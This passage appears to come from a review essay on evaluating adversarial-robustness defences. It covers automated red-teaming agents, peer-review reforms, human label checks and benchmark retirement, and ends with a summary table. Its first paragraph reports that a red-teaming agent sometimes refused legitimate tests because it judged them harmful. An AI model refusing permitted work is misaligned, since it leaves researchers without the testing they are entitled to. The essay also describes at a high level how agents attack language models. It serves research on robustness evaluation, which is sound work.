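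Agents also make routine testing faster. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that turned one operator's plain-language goals into 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. But Llama Scout was a mid-sized model more than a year old, and testing every attack and type of harm would take days. A language model scored the answers, so the success rate depends partly on how accurately it judged them. The agent sometimes refused to run legitimate tests because its safety training led it to treat them as harmful requests.

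An agent that fails to break a defence provides little evidence that the defence works, unless it can break most unsound ones. Suppose 10% of a conference's submissions are sound and an agent breaks 37% of the unsound ones. Only about 15% of the submissions it fails to break will be sound. If the agent breaks 95% of the unsound ones, that share rises to 69%.

Designers could also overfit to the agent. If they can run it before submitting, they will discover which ideas it can't break, and some of these will merely confuse it. In early 2025, obsolete software would have been enough to confuse it. To reduce this risk, organisers could use several agents, replace them often and have a person examine the highest-scoring defences.

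### Changes to peer review

Most proposals for changing peer review address the incentives that Carlini described in 2020. These proposals have less evidence behind them than the technical practices do.

Rando and colleagues advise reviewers to accept narrower claims. For example, reviewers would judge a defence against an attacker limited to 100 queries by whether such attackers exist and whether the defence stops them, even if a white-box attacker could break it. But authors could then choose a weak attacker to make their defence succeed, so this reform works only if reviewers also demand evidence that the attacker is realistic.

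If conferences accepted negative results, designers would have a reason to finish a strong attack on their own defences, but a conference that published every failed defence would soon run out of space. Some journals in other sciences review a study's plan and promise to publish the result whatever it is. A machine-learning conference could do the same for a defence and the attacks planned against it, though researchers often think of the best adaptive attacks only after they have seen the defence fail in some way.

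Many researchers already publish their code, which helps but is not enough, since Carlini and colleagues could not run most of the defences they tried. Trained weights, a complete copy of the software environment and a short test with a known result would solve many of these problems with little extra work for the designer. RobustBench's requirement to supply the trained network has made independent testing routine. Published code also lets outsiders find mistakes that are not visible in the paper, as happened with SABRE.

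Researchers now get more credit for breaking defences, at least in some respects. Carlini and colleagues presented AutoAdvExBench as a talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, which suggests that a leading conference values this work. But that paper introduced a benchmark, and breaking a single defence still earns little credit. A conference could publish single breaks as short notes attached to the papers that proposed the defences. Researchers might then attack the easiest targets, but people who planned to use those defences would still learn that they fail.

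Specialist reviewers would help most where a paper looks convincing but its attack optimises the wrong objective. Such reviewers are scarce, and a careful review may require writing a new attack. AI agents could do some of the initial testing. In March 2025 the models in AutoAdvExBench cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even the most expensive could have attacked sixty submissions for about $220. Human reviewers could then concentrate on the defences that the agents failed to break.

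### People who look at the attacked images

Robust accuracy is meaningful only if the attacked images still fit their original labels. People checked this in 2020 for MNIST and in 2024 for the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified. Both times, they found many images that no longer fitted their labels.

These checks show when the threat model's budget is too large for the labels to stay valid, but not whether the budget leaves out realistic attacks.

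Checking every image would be expensive because each network needs its own set of images. RobustBench lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, and each gets more than 2,400 test images wrong under attack. Three labels per image would total more than 700,000. A random sample of 200 images per network would need fewer than 60,000 labels and would usually estimate each network's share of invalid images to within about six percentage points.

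A team that checks only the images its own network got wrong can raise its score by declaring doubtful ones invalid. Labellers should therefore not know which network an image fooled. They should also see images on which the network kept the original label, since the attack may have changed the correct label for some of those too.

### When to retire a benchmark

Language-model researchers regularly replace tests that have become too easy. Carlini and colleagues recall that models effectively solved GLUE and SuperGLUE, two tests of language understanding, within a year of their release. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, rose from 43% to 90% in three years.

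The CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark may never look solved if robust accuracy levels off near 90%, as Bartoldson and colleagues predict. A better reason to retire it would be that higher scores no longer come with improvement on other tests. Kang and colleagues observed this within one training method when they raised the budget past 4. Researchers could check for it by testing each new record-setting network on held-out attacks and on data from another source.

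Replacing a benchmark removes the comparisons with earlier work, and defence designers will start fitting their methods to the new test as well. Researchers could preserve some of those comparisons by keeping the old benchmark as a check for bugs and basing claims of progress on newer ones. AutoAdvExBench is easier to update, because its maintainers can keep adding defences that the models it tests have not seen during training.

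### The case for keeping a narrow benchmark

Several of the most successful practices work only because the standard problem is narrow. A program can check whether an image stays within the perturbation budget and whether the classifier gets it wrong. AttackBench relies on this automatic check to compare 102 attacks fairly, and Carlini and colleagues cite it as a reason for testing agents on image defences. An agent that attacks a language model needs a judge, which makes mistakes, to decide whether the attack succeeded.

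The narrow rules also made attacks fast enough to run during training. Adversarial training would not exist in its present form without a simple search such as projected gradient descent. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to move on from l_p perturbations, but even they saw the number of papers on the subject as a sign that measurable rules encourage others to build on earlier work.

But the same convenience also drew hundreds of teams to a problem with no known attacker, and many of them reported progress they had not made. Measurable rules helped other researchers expose these errors, but only after the papers had appeared.

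On balance, a shared narrow benchmark is worth keeping for comparing attacks and training methods. It is much less useful when authors present a score on it as evidence of protection. Adding a test on one held-out family of input changes would make that mistake harder, and running the test on a trained network takes far less compute than adversarial training.

The table separates practices that researchers have tried from those that remain mostly proposals.

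| Practice | Status | Gap addressed | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a purpose and a real attacker | Tried, uneven uptake | Threat model, sometimes dataset | A spam filter built against real misspellings | Authors can change the introduction and keep the old experiment |
| Hold out families of changes | Tried | Threat model | Exposed overfitting to l_infinity noise | Designers can tune to public families |
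| Contests with outside attackers | Tried | Attack strength; threat model if the rules are open | An MNIST network survived within the rules and scored 0% outside them | Depends on the attackers' number, skill and variety |
| Test the attacks | Tried | Attack strength | One attack scored 90.9% or 26%, depending on the library | Compares attacks only with known attacks |
| Automated attackers | Tried, improving quickly | Attack strength | Broke 21% and later 37% of published implementations in 2025 | Failure may reflect unusable code |
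| Require code and weights | Tried in part | Attack strength | RobustBench tests supplied networks independently | Software ages, and many repositories don't run |
| Human checks of images | Tried on a small scale | Threat model | 727 of 2,629 attacked images were invalid | Expensive, and selective checks favour the tested network |
| Accept narrow or negative results | Proposed | Threat model and attack strength | No direct test | Authors may choose a conveniently weak attacker |
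| Credit single breaks | Mostly proposed | Attack strength | Conferences accept attacks on many defences at once | Attackers may pick the easiest targets |
| Recruit specialist reviewers | Proposed | Attack strength | No direct test | Too few experts |
| Retire worn-out benchmarks | Routine for language models, proposed for robustness | Dataset, sometimes threat model | Models outgrew GLUE and SuperGLUE within a year | Breaks comparisons with earlier work |
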